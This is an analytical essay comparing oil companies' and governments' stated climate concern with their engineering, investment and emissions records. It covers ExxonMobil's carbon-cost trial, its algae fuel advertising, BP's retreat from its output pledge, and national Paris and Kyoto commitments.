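Shell announced in 1989 that it was raising the Troll platform to allow for sea-level rise from global warming, so its public statements then matched its engineering. By the mid-1990s it had joined the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against climate regulation. In a 1995 mission statement, the coalition dismissed sea-level rise as largely "speculation" and suggested that warmer air might bring more snow to the ice caps. Shell left the coalition in 1998.

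The evidence about Exxon itself is thinner. It owned part of Europipe, whose engineers called climate change a "most uncertain parameter", and it was involved in the two Canadian projects through Imperial. For Mackenzie, Imperial considered warming because a regulator required it to, and concluded that warming was unlikely to affect the project in any meaningful way, so the assessment reveals very little about what the company believed.

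Alan Jeffers, an ExxonMobil spokesman, told the reporters that engineers on major projects routinely allow for many risks, "likely and unlikely". His defence has some merit, since a company can sincerely think warming is uncertain and still pay for another metre of concrete. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which paid for some of the research on Exxon's advertising, also helped fund the reporting, though the newspaper says funders had no influence over it.

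The engineering is harder to reconcile with the companies' public argument that uncertainty was a reason to wait. On their own projects, they treated an uncertain danger as something to insure against. They could reply that cutting the world's emissions costs far more than raising a platform's deck. But that argument is about the cost of acting, c, and in public they had often argued instead about whether anybody could know the probability of harm, p.

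### Thinner ice in the Beaufort Sea

Warming could also save Exxon money. *Climate Change Impacts on Northern Offshore Petroleum Operations*, a 1992 company paper, examined the effects on Exxon's operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. It forecast a "much thinner ice sheet" and said offshore operations would become "easier and less costly" if the ice changed as predicted. The quotations come from an opinion piece in Truthout, which says the Massachusetts attorney general disclosed the paper in a court filing in April 2026.

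A company planning where to drill wants an accurate ice forecast, so the paper is better evidence of what Exxon believed than an advertisement would be. But the paper's conclusion was conditional, and a company can estimate the savings from thinner ice without being sure that the ice will thin. Truthout, which supports the lawsuits against oil companies, does not report who at Exxon read the paper or whether anyone changed a drilling plan because of it. A revised budget or a lighter rig design would be much stronger evidence.

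The paper fits what reporters had already found in public archives. Jerving, Jennings and colleagues (2015), writing in the Los Angeles Times, described a team that was closely studying how warming would affect the company's operations, including the trouble that thawing ground could cause for pipelines. They also found that in 1990 Exxon's board had turned down a shareholder's request for a plan to cut emissions, on the grounds that "the projection of future effects" was "very unclear". Two years later, the Beaufort Sea paper applied climate projections to drilling costs.

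### Two carbon prices at ExxonMobil

Oil companies can also lose money if governments restrict emissions, and Exxon seems to have considered this early. Global Issues' *Big Oil Privately Accepted Global Warming, but Publicly Battled Climate Science* (2015) describes a 2014 email from Lenny Bernstein, an Exxon employee in the 1980s, about the Natuna gas field off Indonesia. The field held so much carbon dioxide that releasing it would have added about 1% to the world's emissions in 1981. According to the article, Exxon decided against the field after learning of the carbon dioxide and of possible future limits on carbon. Passing up a gas field costs far more than raising a deck, but the evidence for Exxon's reasons is a recollection from three decades later.

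From 2007, ExxonMobil used two figures to estimate the risk from climate regulation, and these figures became the subject of a fraud trial in New York.

The first was the proxy cost of carbon, a price per tonne of carbon dioxide that a company assumes in its planning to represent future climate policy. ExxonMobil told investors that its proxy cost in rich countries would approach $60 in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Its analysts used the proxy cost to estimate how far taxes, efficiency standards and similar policies would reduce global demand for oil and gas. They compared that demand with supply, and senior managers used the results to set the oil and gas prices that the whole company had to use when judging investments.

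The second number, which the company called a greenhouse gas (GHG) cost, was what a government might charge a particular project for its own emissions. Planners entered it as an expense in the project's budget. The company listed default values for about 150 business units in an internal manual, the DataGuide, and told planners to replace them where they had better local information. These values were generally lower than the proxy cost, and the company did not publish them.

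In an example with invented numbers, a project sells 10 million barrels of oil a year and emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide in producing them. If the company expects climate policy to lower the price of oil from $70 to $65 a barrel, the project's expected revenue falls by $50 million a year. That lower price already includes the effect of the proxy cost. If the local government also taxes a fifth of the project's own emissions at $20 a tonne, the project pays $4 million a year in tax. If the planners had charged all its emissions at $80 a tonne, they would have entered $80 million rather than $4 million.

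New York's attorney general argued that investors had reason to expect something like the $80 million. In a 2014 report, *Managing the Risks*, ExxonMobil described the proxy cost and said it required its businesses to include "GHG costs", "where appropriate", when they asked for money. The state said a reasonable investor would treat the two costs as interchangeable, according to the law firm White & Case (2019). A lawyer for the state told the court that the company had "applied much lower costs or no costs at all" (PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks*).

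ExxonMobil answered in its *Pre-Trial Memorandum* (2019) that the two numbers measured different things. A tax on motorists would reduce demand for petrol without raising an oil field's costs, so it belonged only in the first number. The company added that it "had no reason to deceive itself into making bad investments".

### Why New York lost

After a twelve-day trial, Ostrager (2019), in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, found for the company on every claim. Although New York did not have to prove that ExxonMobil intended to deceive anyone, it had to show that the company's statements were misleading and that they would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and the judge thought it had shown neither.

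On the first point, the judge accepted that the two costs were different and that the company's reports had presented them as different. This seems right about *Managing the Risks*, but less clearly so about its companion report, *Energy and Climate*, which described the company's $80 proxy cost and then called it "this GHG cost". The judge acknowledged that some employees had used the terms loosely in internal documents, but didn't think it mattered.

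He had more evidence on the second point. The state called no investor who claimed to have been misled. The only stock analyst it called had read the reports about a year after they came out and recalled learning nothing new from them. ExxonMobil's share price did not rise when the company published them. Investors also couldn't have used the internal figures in their own calculations, because the company had told them it did not publish the economics of its projects.

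The state's expert, Peter Boukouzis, replaced the GHG costs in 27 of the company's internal models with the higher proxy cost. The average return on the projects was still 12.7%, and none became unprofitable. The judge found serious errors in this work, and the company did not use at least 19 of the models to make investment decisions. But if the result is even roughly right, ExxonMobil had little to gain by choosing the lower number, and its choice reveals less about its intentions than the state supposed.

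Twenty-four of the 27 models were for projects in Alberta, where the law taxed only part of a project's emissions. The state complained that planners had assumed the existing charge would not rise. The judge replied that if the planners were wrong, the difference would appear in the company's later accounts. That may answer a complaint about investors, but it doesn't explain why a company that expected carbon prices in rich countries to reach $80 a ton by 2040 assumed so much less for a project in Canada.

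Rex Tillerson, the former chief executive, offered an explanation in his testimony. He said that Alberta needed the jobs and taxes from its oil sands, and that its government did not want to put the industry out of business. He may well have believed this. But the claim that "ExxonMobil had no reason to deceive itself" assumes that everyone in the company had the same interests, and a local team competing for money might prefer a low estimate even if the shareholders would not. In June 2014 the company partly aligned the two numbers for rich countries from 2030, assuming that governments would have adopted a general carbon tax by then.

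New York declined to appeal the ruling, as ExxonMobil (2020) told a federal court, but the state Attorney General's Office has said it disagrees with the decision.

### A belief about regulation

Even if New York had won, the case would have revealed little about what ExxonMobil thought of global warming, because a proxy cost is a forecast of what governments will do. An executive who thinks the science is nonsense should still use a high proxy cost if he expects voters to demand a carbon tax, and he should use zero if he expects catastrophic warming but no political response.

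ExxonMobil's method for choosing its proxy cost confirms this. According to its pre-trial memorandum, its analysts started in 2007 from the price that would make it worthwhile to capture and store carbon dioxide, and prices in Europe's emissions trading system. Neither is an estimate of how much the Earth will warm or what the damage will cost. In *Managing the Risks*, the company distinguished its proxy cost from the social cost of carbon, which it said involved "subjective speculation on future climate impacts".

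The number is still evidence of what ExxonMobil expected from governments. In the same report, the company said it was confident that none of its oil and gas reserves would become "stranded", or left unsold. Together, the two statements suggest that it expected a carbon charge too low to threaten its business. Its engineers' assumptions about ice and sea level are better evidence of what it thought about the climate, even though the sums involved were small.

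### Getting documents out of the companies

Reporters found many of the earlier planning documents in a Calgary museum and at the University of Texas. The DataGuide and the Beaufort Sea paper became public through lawsuits. Once a judge has refused to dismiss a case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a company to comply. According to ExxonMobil's memorandum, New York obtained more than four million pages this way.

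Most of those pages never reach the public. In Massachusetts, the two sides asked the court in 2022 to approve a *Confidentiality Stipulation and Protective Order* covering what they exchanged. Outsiders generally see a document only when one side attaches it to a public filing or uses it at trial, and lawyers choose the documents that help their case. Massachusetts disclosed the Beaufort Sea paper while arguing for permission to question ExxonMobil about more subjects. Because lawyers select what becomes public, there is good reason to see the rest of the file before deciding what the company believed.

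The same caution applies to collections by campaigners. Carpenter and Allen (2026) compiled *Climate Fraud 101* for the Center for Climate Integrity, which wants to hold oil companies liable. It contains 101 documents from archives, lawsuits and subpoenas. The collection helps readers find the originals, but its claim that the industry "lied" needs checking against them.

The Massachusetts case has produced new evidence but no verdict. The state sued ExxonMobil in October 2019, during the New York trial, for misleading investors and consumers. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2021 (Climate Litigation Database, *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*). In 2025 the court ordered the consultancy McKinsey to hand over two documents about its work for ExxonMobil, including notes of interviews with ExxonMobil's lawyers about the risks the company faced. ExxonMobil called the case baseless when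 it was filed and is now trying to limit the questioning of its witnesses. It describes the state's planned questioning, which covers hundreds of topics and goes back nearly 50 years, as a "massive fishing expedition" (Manganis, 2026, *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'*). *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 7 October 2026) reports that the state's filings contained previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

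*Suncor v. Boulder County* will affect how much more becomes public elsewhere about oil companies' use of climate forecasts. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for damage from climate change, alleging that the companies had marketed fossil fuels deceptively. The companies say federal law bars the suit, and the Trump administration supports them. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. It will probably not rule before spring 2027, according to KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026). The justices could decide that the appeal came too early and send the case back without ruling on whether federal law bars the suit.

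Nearly 60 state and local governments have brought climate suits against energy companies since 2017, and lower courts disagree about whether federal law bars them (National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*). A broad Supreme Court ruling for the companies could end many of these cases before anyone has to produce documents. Massachusetts may be less exposed because it is seeking penalties for deception rather than compensation for the effects of emissions. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the Boulder case, so the court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado decision in place and let Boulder's suit continue (CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*).

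## Oil companies' climate pledges and their retreat from them

By the late 2010s the big Western oil companies had largely stopped disputing in public that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and some promised to act on it. The companies now stated more concern than their spending showed, which is the usual gap between stated and revealed beliefs. Exxon had the opposite gap during its years of public doubt.

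In 2015, ExxonMobil announced its support for the Paris Agreement, the treaty in which countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C. Michigan Public's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023) reports that executives still privately questioned how dangerous climate change was and whether the world needed to use less oil and gas, though the company had stopped voicing such doubts in public. The article draws on internal documents from Rex Tillerson's years as chief executive. If those doubts were sincere, the company was now overstating its leaders' concern.

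### BP's output target

In February 2020 BP promised to reach net zero by 2050 or sooner, meaning it would add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removed. It was the first of the largest oil companies to do so, according to JPT's *bp transitions back ramps up oil and gas spending*. The same year its chief executive, Bernard Looney, said that by 2030 BP would produce 40% less oil and gas than in 2019.

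The output cut was the expensive part because it meant giving up sales. An oil company can cut emissions from its own wells and refineries and still sell as much fuel as before, but most of the emissions come from customers burning the fuel (over 90% in Shell's case).

BP lowered the target in 2023 and dropped it in February 2025. The table shows each goal alongside BP's capital spending, the money it invests in long-lived assets such as wells and wind farms. Output figures include gas, converted to barrels of oil equivalent.

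| Date | Goal for output in 2030 | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% below 2019, or about 1.6 million barrels a day | $750 million on low-carbon energy that year, with aims of $3–4 billion a year by 2025 and $5 billion by 2030 |
| 2023 | 25% below 2019, or 2 million barrels a day | Less on lower-carbon technologies in both 2022 and 2023 than in 2021 |
| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day | $13–15 billion a year in total up to 2027, with about $10 billion for oil and gas and $1.5–2 billion for the energy transition |

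The 2020 spending figures come from *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022). The comparison with 2021 comes from *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a congressional staff report by House Oversight Committee Democrats and the Senate Budget Committee. The 2025 plan set BP's spending range for 2026 as well.

BP's reversal was smaller in terms of production than its statements suggested. Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) gives the 2023 target as 2 million barrels a day, which implies that BP produced about 2.7 million in 2019. By 2024 it was producing 2.36 million, roughly a tenth less, and in 2025 it gave up on further cuts. Even if BP meets its new goal, it will produce slightly less in 2030 than in 2019.

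BP's spending followed a similar pattern. BP cut its planned transition spending by more than $5 billion a year, according to Business Recorder's *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift*. The reduced budget is still at least double the $750 million that BP reported for low-carbon energy in 2020. The comparison is rough, because BP's categories have changed and at times included convenience stores at petrol stations. But it suggests that BP mostly abandoned a plan to spend, and that the plan had always been far larger than its spending when it made the pledge.

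BP did meet one of its climate targets. It had aimed to cut emissions from its own operations by 20% by 2025 and reported a cut of 38%, according to the Energy Institute. It now aims to cut them by 45–50% by 2030.

### Shell's carbon intensity

Shell's pledges were less direct than BP's. In 2021 it set targets for cutting its carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of energy it sells, by 20% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 100% by 2050, all relative to 2016. In March 2024 it loosened the 2030 target to 15–20% and dropped the 2035 target, but kept the 2050 target.

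A company can meet an intensity target without selling any less oil. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sells 100 units of energy from oil and gas, each causing 80 kg of emissions. If it adds 25 units of wind power, which cause none, its average emissions per unit fall from 80 to 64 kg. Its intensity has fallen by 20%, but its total emissions haven't changed.

Shell had also promised to invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020. Li and colleagues found a published figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. They describe this as less than half of what Shell had pledged. That is true of the top of the range, but the figure was only $0.1 billion below the bottom, in a year when the pandemic had slashed oil companies' earnings. The bigger problem is that Shell didn't publish figures for the other two years, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its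 promise in those years.

### Four companies' words and money

Li and colleagues compared what BP, Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil said, promised and did from 2009 to 2020. They counted how often 39 terms, such as "climate" and "low-carbon", appeared in the companies' annual reports. They also scored each company's strategy every year on 25 questions, 14 about pledges and disclosure and 11 about actions. A company scored +1 for a step towards clean energy, −1 for a step away and 0 if there was no evidence. They then looked at investment, earnings, output, reserves and sales.

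The European companies changed their language most. BP used terms about climate change 22 times in its 2009 report and 326 times in 2020, while Chevron used the word "climate" only 45 times over all 12 years. BP also scored highest on strategy, but mostly because of its pledges, and the two American companies never scored above zero for actions.

The companies' spending shifted much less. Between 2010 and the third quarter of 2018, BP put just over 2% of its capital spending into clean energy, Shell 1.3%, and Chevron and ExxonMobil about 0.2% each. BP had the most renewable capacity of the four, about as much as two large gas-fired power stations. In 2019, when BP said it would shift investment away from oil and gas, it also took on new exploration areas covering 58,000 square kilometres.

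Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing, or claiming to be greener than one is, are well founded. Their evidence supports this for the decade, but it can't show whether BP meant its 2020 pledge. The clean-energy investment figures stop in 2018, two years before Looney announced the output cut, and oil projects that started up in 2020 would have needed approval years earlier.

Production is also an unreliable guide to intentions. ExxonMobil was the only one of the four companies whose production fell consistently, from 4.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 3.8 million in 2020. It had not promised to cut production, and Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the market. An observer who judged the companies by production alone would have concluded that ExxonMobil was the most worried about the climate.

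ExxonMobil refused to promise a production cut, arguing in 2020 that if a single company produced less, others would produce more and the world would burn just as much fuel. It was claiming, in effect, that its own cuts would remove none of the risk (an e of zero in the inequality). That claim is too strong, since rivals rarely replace every barrel.

### ExxonMobil's algae fuel

ExxonMobil preferred to advertise its research. In 2009 it announced that it would invest $600 million in making fuel from algae with the biotechnology company Synthetic Genomics, as Scientific American's *ExxonMobil Bets $600 Million on Algae* reported. By the time it ended the programme in 2023, it had spent about $350 million on the research and nearly $175 million on advertising it, according to public information that the congressional staff cite. Algae experts have said that developing a commercial fuel would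 have cost billions of dollars.

In March 2018 ExxonMobil (2018) announced that its algae fuel programme was targeting 10,000 barrels a day by 2025. Below the headline, the company was more careful, writing that the work "could lead to the technical ability" to produce that much and that larger-scale production would need more research. Vijay Swarup, who later wrote the company's reply to Supran and Oreskes, called outdoor testing "a critical next step". Also in 2018, the company presented a plan to raise its oil and gas output by a million barrels a day by 2025, according to E&E News' *Exxon’s climate fix is algae. Experts say it won’t work*. That planned increase was a hundred times the algae target.

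Its staff knew the schedule was doubtful. In a 2018 presentation, the company described algae fuel as "still decades away from the scale we need". In a 2017 email, an employee recalled a senior vice president's comments about the original advertisements "getting too far out there". Another employee worried that the pictures in one advertisement might suggest the company was already scaling up production. A colleague replied that the pictures had to hold people's attention and had "tested very well".

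Joseph Weissman, a scientist who had worked on the programme, went further under oath in the Massachusetts lawsuit. Lawyers asked him whether a statement in a 2018 press release, apparently the March one, was misleading. "All the clauses in there are patently false," he replied. "And I told them so." According to Truthout, he also called the project a "dead end".

"Patently false" is a strong description of a forecast hedged with "could", and other scientists were more hopeful. Todd Peterson, who was chief technology officer at ExxonMobil's partner (now called Viridos) until 2018, said in The Nation's *The Big Oil Firms Are Giving Up on Researching Algae Biofuels* that ExxonMobil's scientists had seemed serious. One strain had reached 10 grams of oil per square metre, while a commercial fuel would need 15 outdoors. But Weissman's second sentence matters more than his first, because if he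 warned colleagues before the release went out, the company published the target knowing that one of its own experts rejected it.

ExxonMobil kept promoting algae fuel after further warnings. In 2020 its researchers reported that algae produced only a fraction of the target amount of oil outside the laboratory, while executives were telling investors the fuel was a near-term breakthrough, according to Business Report's *ExxonMobil promoted a biofuels breakthrough despite internal doubts*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

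The research was probably sincere, but the advertising had a separate purpose. In an internal memo quoted by Truthout, the company said it wanted consumers to "believe ExxonMobil is committed to helping solve climate change". An observer who treated the $350 million as a costly signal of concern would have been misled, because a company that expected no fuel might still have spent that much to improve its reputation.

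### What Congress found in the files

The algae emails come from an investigation that Democrats on the House Oversight Committee began in 2021. They subpoenaed documents from ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and two lobby groups, and published their final report with Senate colleagues in April 2024. They say the six organizations withheld or heavily redacted more than 4,000 documents.

Some of the files show a company working against a policy it supported in public. In 2018, Washington state voted on whether to tax carbon. Shell wanted to appear neutral on the vote and still be known as a champion of carbon pricing, but it was paying a trade association that funded the campaign against the tax, and it had to admit this when the payments became public. The Shell manager who described the episode in an email added that many in the company thought the proposal was flawed. That may be true, but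 Shell could have said so before the vote.

Other documents are weaker evidence than the staff suggest. The staff say ExxonMobil "clearly understood" that its investment strategy was inconsistent with the Paris Agreement. They quote a 2018 email in which an official wrote that he did not see the world "even approaching" a path to 2°C, but he was predicting what governments would do. A company can support a treaty, expect countries to break it and plan for the resulting oil demand. It would be misleading only if it told investors that its plans assumed the treaty would succeed.

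Shell's internal guidance told employees to call net zero "a collective ambition for the world" and not a Shell target. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Congress Releases New Evidence of Big Oil Climate Disinformation* dates the guidance to January 2020. Shell announced its own net-zero target later that year, so the guidance may have been accurate when Shell issued it.

After an earlier release of documents, BP told Fox Business that its commitment to the energy transition was clear and it had set near-term targets to match (*House Oversight Committee publishes internal energy company documents, alleges emissions 'deception'*). In 2023, it lowered its target for cutting oil and gas output. A spokesperson for Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, said Democrats should stop pursuing old allegations outside the committee's remit (E&E News, *Takeaways from the Democrats’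 trove of Big Oil documents*). In these replies, neither BP nor the spokesperson disputed the contents of the documents.

### Why BP dropped its pledge

BP's leaders may never have believed in the output cut. They may have meant it, but only as long as oil prices, government policy and shareholders allowed. Or the people who believed in it may have left the company. The evidence would look different in each case.

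If BP never meant to cut output, its plans from 2020 should include barrels that it had publicly promised not to produce. No such plan has been published. The congressional staff's closest evidence is an email from June 2019, in which BP's head of climate policy wrote that publicly backing net zero by 2050 went "a bit too far". The staff take this to mean that he thought BP could not reach the target, but the reason he gave was that the goal would require policies likely to put some of BP's assets at risk, which the company had not discussed. He was advising BP not to claim a commitment that it did not make until eight months later.

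The evidence of insincerity is much stronger for ExxonMobil's algae target, because the "decades away" presentation dates from the same year as the press release. A company that recorded private doubts before making a pledge may simply have changed its mind in between.

BP's retreat began before its change of leaders, though the new chief executive may have sped it up. BP lowered the target from 40% to 25% while Looney was still in charge. He left in 2023 over his personal conduct, and his successor, Murray Auchincloss, dropped the target. Auchincloss had been finance chief under Looney (Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment*), so he didn't bring an outsider's views.

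The order of events best fits a conditional pledge, which BP could drop without anyone there changing their mind about global warming. BP made the pledge in 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil and giving up future output looked cheap. Oil companies' profits then rose to record levels from 2021, so the cost of the cut (c in the inequality) rose too, and BP reduced its target in 2023. When it dropped the target altogether, it said its aims were cash flow, returns and shareholder value, in an announcement reproduced in KeyFacts Energy's *bp Announces Fundamental Reset Strategy* (2025). In between, Shell weakened its own targets, under different leaders but in the same market. BP kept its target for operational emissions, which it could meet without selling less oil.

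This explanation is also the easiest to invent afterwards, because some price or policy has always changed by the time a company breaks a promise. It would be more convincing if BP had named its conditions in 2020, for example by promising to cut output by 40% unless oil rose above a certain price. Without that, the best evidence would be the oil prices and profits that BP's board assumed when it approved the cut. If the plan made money only with cheap oil, and the directors knew this, they approved a conditional plan and let the public believe it was firm.

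## National climate pledges and actual emissions

Governments also promise to cut emissions, but unlike BP they do it under a treaty, the Paris Agreement. Each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and files it with the United Nations. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but the treaty has no penalty for countries that miss their pledges.

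Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the treaty's temperature goal and with their current policies. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, published in October, estimated that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Governments promised too little to meet the treaty's goal, and this accounts for more of the shortfall than their failure to keep those promises.

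### Three comparisons

People often confuse three comparisons. The emissions gap is the difference between emissions if countries meet their pledges and emissions consistent with the Paris temperature goal. The implementation gap is the difference between emissions if countries meet their pledges and emissions under current policies. The third comparison, possible only after a pledge's deadline has passed, is between the pledge and actual emissions.

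The emissions gap compares countries' pledges with the temperature goal, not with what countries actually do. Governments agreed on the goal together, but it committed no single country to a particular cut, and each government then decided separately what to pledge. A large gap shows that the pledged cuts are too small to meet the goal, and it can stay large even if every country keeps its pledge.

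In 2026 UNEP measured this gap against the most ambitious path it still considered possible. On that path, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then has roughly an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Following that path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The latest national pledges, if carried out in full, would reduce them by 11–15%, about a quarter to a third of the required cut.

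Six days later, UN Climate Change, which runs the treaty negotiations, reported that the pledges would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, a tenth of the 60% that scientists consider necessary for 1.5°C, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The cut rises to 9% if countries also meet their conditional pledges, which typically depend on outside help such as foreign finance. A tenth is a much bleaker fraction than UNEP's, partly because UN Climate Change measured from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025, so the same level of emissions in 2035 counts as a smaller cut. It also used a more demanding path as its benchmark.

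UNEP used a stricter benchmark until 2026, when it dropped it because countries could no longer reach it. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of UNEP's summary, gives the gap in 2035 as 16 billion tonnes if countries meet all their pledges, including the conditional ones. Measured against the previous year's path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The change of benchmark therefore reduced the gap by 9 billion tonnes without requiring any government to pledge more.

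The implementation gap is a better test of whether governments mean what they say. UNEP expresses this gap in degrees of warming by 2100, as does *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) from Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project.

| If countries ... | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| continue with current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
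| also meet their long-term targets, such as net zero | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

If every government kept its pledges for 2030 and 2035, the world would warm by only 0.1–0.2°C less than on current policies. Meeting the long-term targets would reduce warming by another 0.5°C. Most countries with such targets aim to reach net zero in 2050, with dates ranging from 2040 to 2070, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). The largest gap between promises and policy is therefore in promises that fall due long after most of today's leaders have left office, so leaders give up very little by making them.

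Some governments set targets that are weaker than what their existing policies will achieve, and the 0.1°C in Climate Action Tracker's figures does not capture this. In those cases the researchers count the policies instead of the target, which is sensible for projecting temperatures. But it means that a country can avoid contributing to the implementation gap by promising nothing new.

### Why the gap shrank in 2026

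In 2025 UNEP projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries met their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, a difference of 0.3–0.5°C. A year later the difference had shrunk to 0.2°C because the projection for pledges rose while the one for current policies stayed the same.

The main reason was that the United States had formally left the Paris Agreement, so UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with a projection of current American policies. Mail & Guardian reports that, apart from this change, countries had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

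Suppose three countries each pledge to emit 10 units but are heading for 12, so the implementation gap is 6. If one of them withdraws and analysts replace its pledge with the 12 units it is heading for, the implementation gap falls to 4, although the three countries will emit as much as before. The emissions gap grows by 2, because the total used to calculate it rises from 30 to 32.

Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds only 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. UNEP also attributes part of the worse outlook to revised estimates of past emissions. *India's emissions remain low per capita despite economic growth, says UNEP* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that pledges filed since the previous report made a negligible difference.

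The size of the implementation gap is a poor measure of sincerity, since the gap shrank as the world's second-largest emitter withdrew from the Paris Agreement. BP likewise closed the gap between its promise and its plans in 2025 by dropping its target for cutting output, without reducing oil production.

### The United States, the European Union, China and India

UNEP expects only six members of the G20, a group of large economies, to meet their unconditional targets for 2030 with current policies. They are China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye.

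Keeping a climate pledge may not show concern about the climate. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that Russia and Türkiye filed pledges in 2025 that seemed less ambitious than their existing energy policies. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that Türkiye's emissions rose by more in 2025 than those of any country except the United States. Indonesia's emissions also rose.

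The four largest emitters differ in what they promised as much as in what they did:

| | Latest target | On course for its 2030 target? | Emissions in 2025 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | At least 7% below their peak by 2035 | Likely | Up |
| United States | 61% below 2005 by 2035, since abandoned | Target withdrawn | Up by 133 million tonnes |
| India | 47% below 2005 by 2035, per unit of economic output | Likely | Little changed |
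| European Union | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 by 2035 | Unclear | Down |

President Biden's government set the American target. By the time President Trump abandoned it, the country had cut its emissions by 17%. The Nation Thailand compares that cut with the target, which makes the failure look bigger than it was, since the deadline was still ten years away. A fairer test is the 2015 pledge by President Obama's government to cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. The country fell well short of it.

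In 2025, U.S. emissions rose instead. The increase made up 70% of the growth among countries whose emissions rose that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). UNEP attributed the increase to higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power. The administration has ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned, weakened vehicle fuel-efficiency standards and ended tax credits for solar and wind projects, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

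Trump has also called climate change a hoax, and his government told UNEP that it "does not endorse or agree with" the 2026 report's analysis. The federal government no longer has the usual gap between words and actions, because it now says it isn't worried and acts accordingly. Under Biden it said it was worried and did less than it had promised, but anyone who cares about emissions would still prefer that government.

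The European Union has the best record of the four on cutting emissions. In 2024 it was the only one of the six largest emitters to reduce its emissions, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025), and it reduced them again in 2025. Its 2035 target also implies a larger absolute reduction than any other G20 member's. Yet UNEP couldn't tell whether the EU would meet its 2030 target of cutting emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels. The EU would miss that target if it cut emissions by 50%, while a country that had pledged to limit emissions growth to 20% would keep its pledge if its emissions rose by 15%.

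Analysts consider China's 2035 target easily achievable, and it doesn't limit how much emissions may rise in the near term. Because the government measures the cut from a future peak, a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the latest global data are still provisional, and so is the increase in China's emissions in 2025. Carbon Brief had earlier reported that China's emissions could peak that year.

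Even so, the target implies the second-largest absolute reduction in the G20 after the EU's, and Climate Action Tracker says China is installing renewable power at a record pace. The Chinese government may prefer to promise less than it expects to deliver. In that case, an observer who judged its concern by its pledge would underestimate what it is prepared to do. But China also imports a lot of oil and makes most of the world's solar panels, so it has reasons to build renewables that are unrelated to warming. Climate Action Tracker makes a similar point about the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which reminded importing countries how exposed they are when fuel shipments stop.

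India's target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy (Rai, 2026, *India likely to meet climate targets*), so its total emissions can still grow. Total emissions are the size of the economy multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If India's economy were four times as large in 2035 as in 2005 (a figure chosen for illustration), India could meet its target by cutting emissions per unit of output by 47%, and its total emissions would still be 4 × 0.53, or 2.12, times their 2005 level.

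India's target could still be sincere. The country emitted 3.1 tonnes per person in 2025, compared with 11.4 in China, 17.6 in the United States and a world average of 6.4. For a poorer country, the cost of a strict limit on total emissions (c in the inequality) includes forgoing electricity and industry that richer countries already have. A government could be very worried about warming and still reject such a limit. So both India's success in meeting an undemanding target and its rising emissions are weak evidence of how worried its government is.

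### Kyoto's perfect score

Most Paris pledges have not reached their deadlines, so the Kyoto Protocol is a better source of pledges that have. In this 1997 treaty, industrialised countries accepted binding limits on their average emissions from 2008 to 2012. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, checked the final data and found that all 36 countries that fully participated had complied.

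Only nine of the 36 countries emitted more than their limits. The treaty let those nine make up the difference by buying carbon units from elsewhere, and they did. As a group, the 36 beat their targets by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

Shishlov and his colleagues estimated that 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", surplus allowances that countries had received without having to cut emissions. Negotiators had based the limits on 1990 emissions, but heavy industry in Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries collapsed soon afterwards. By 1997, these countries were already emitting far less than the limits they were agreeing to.

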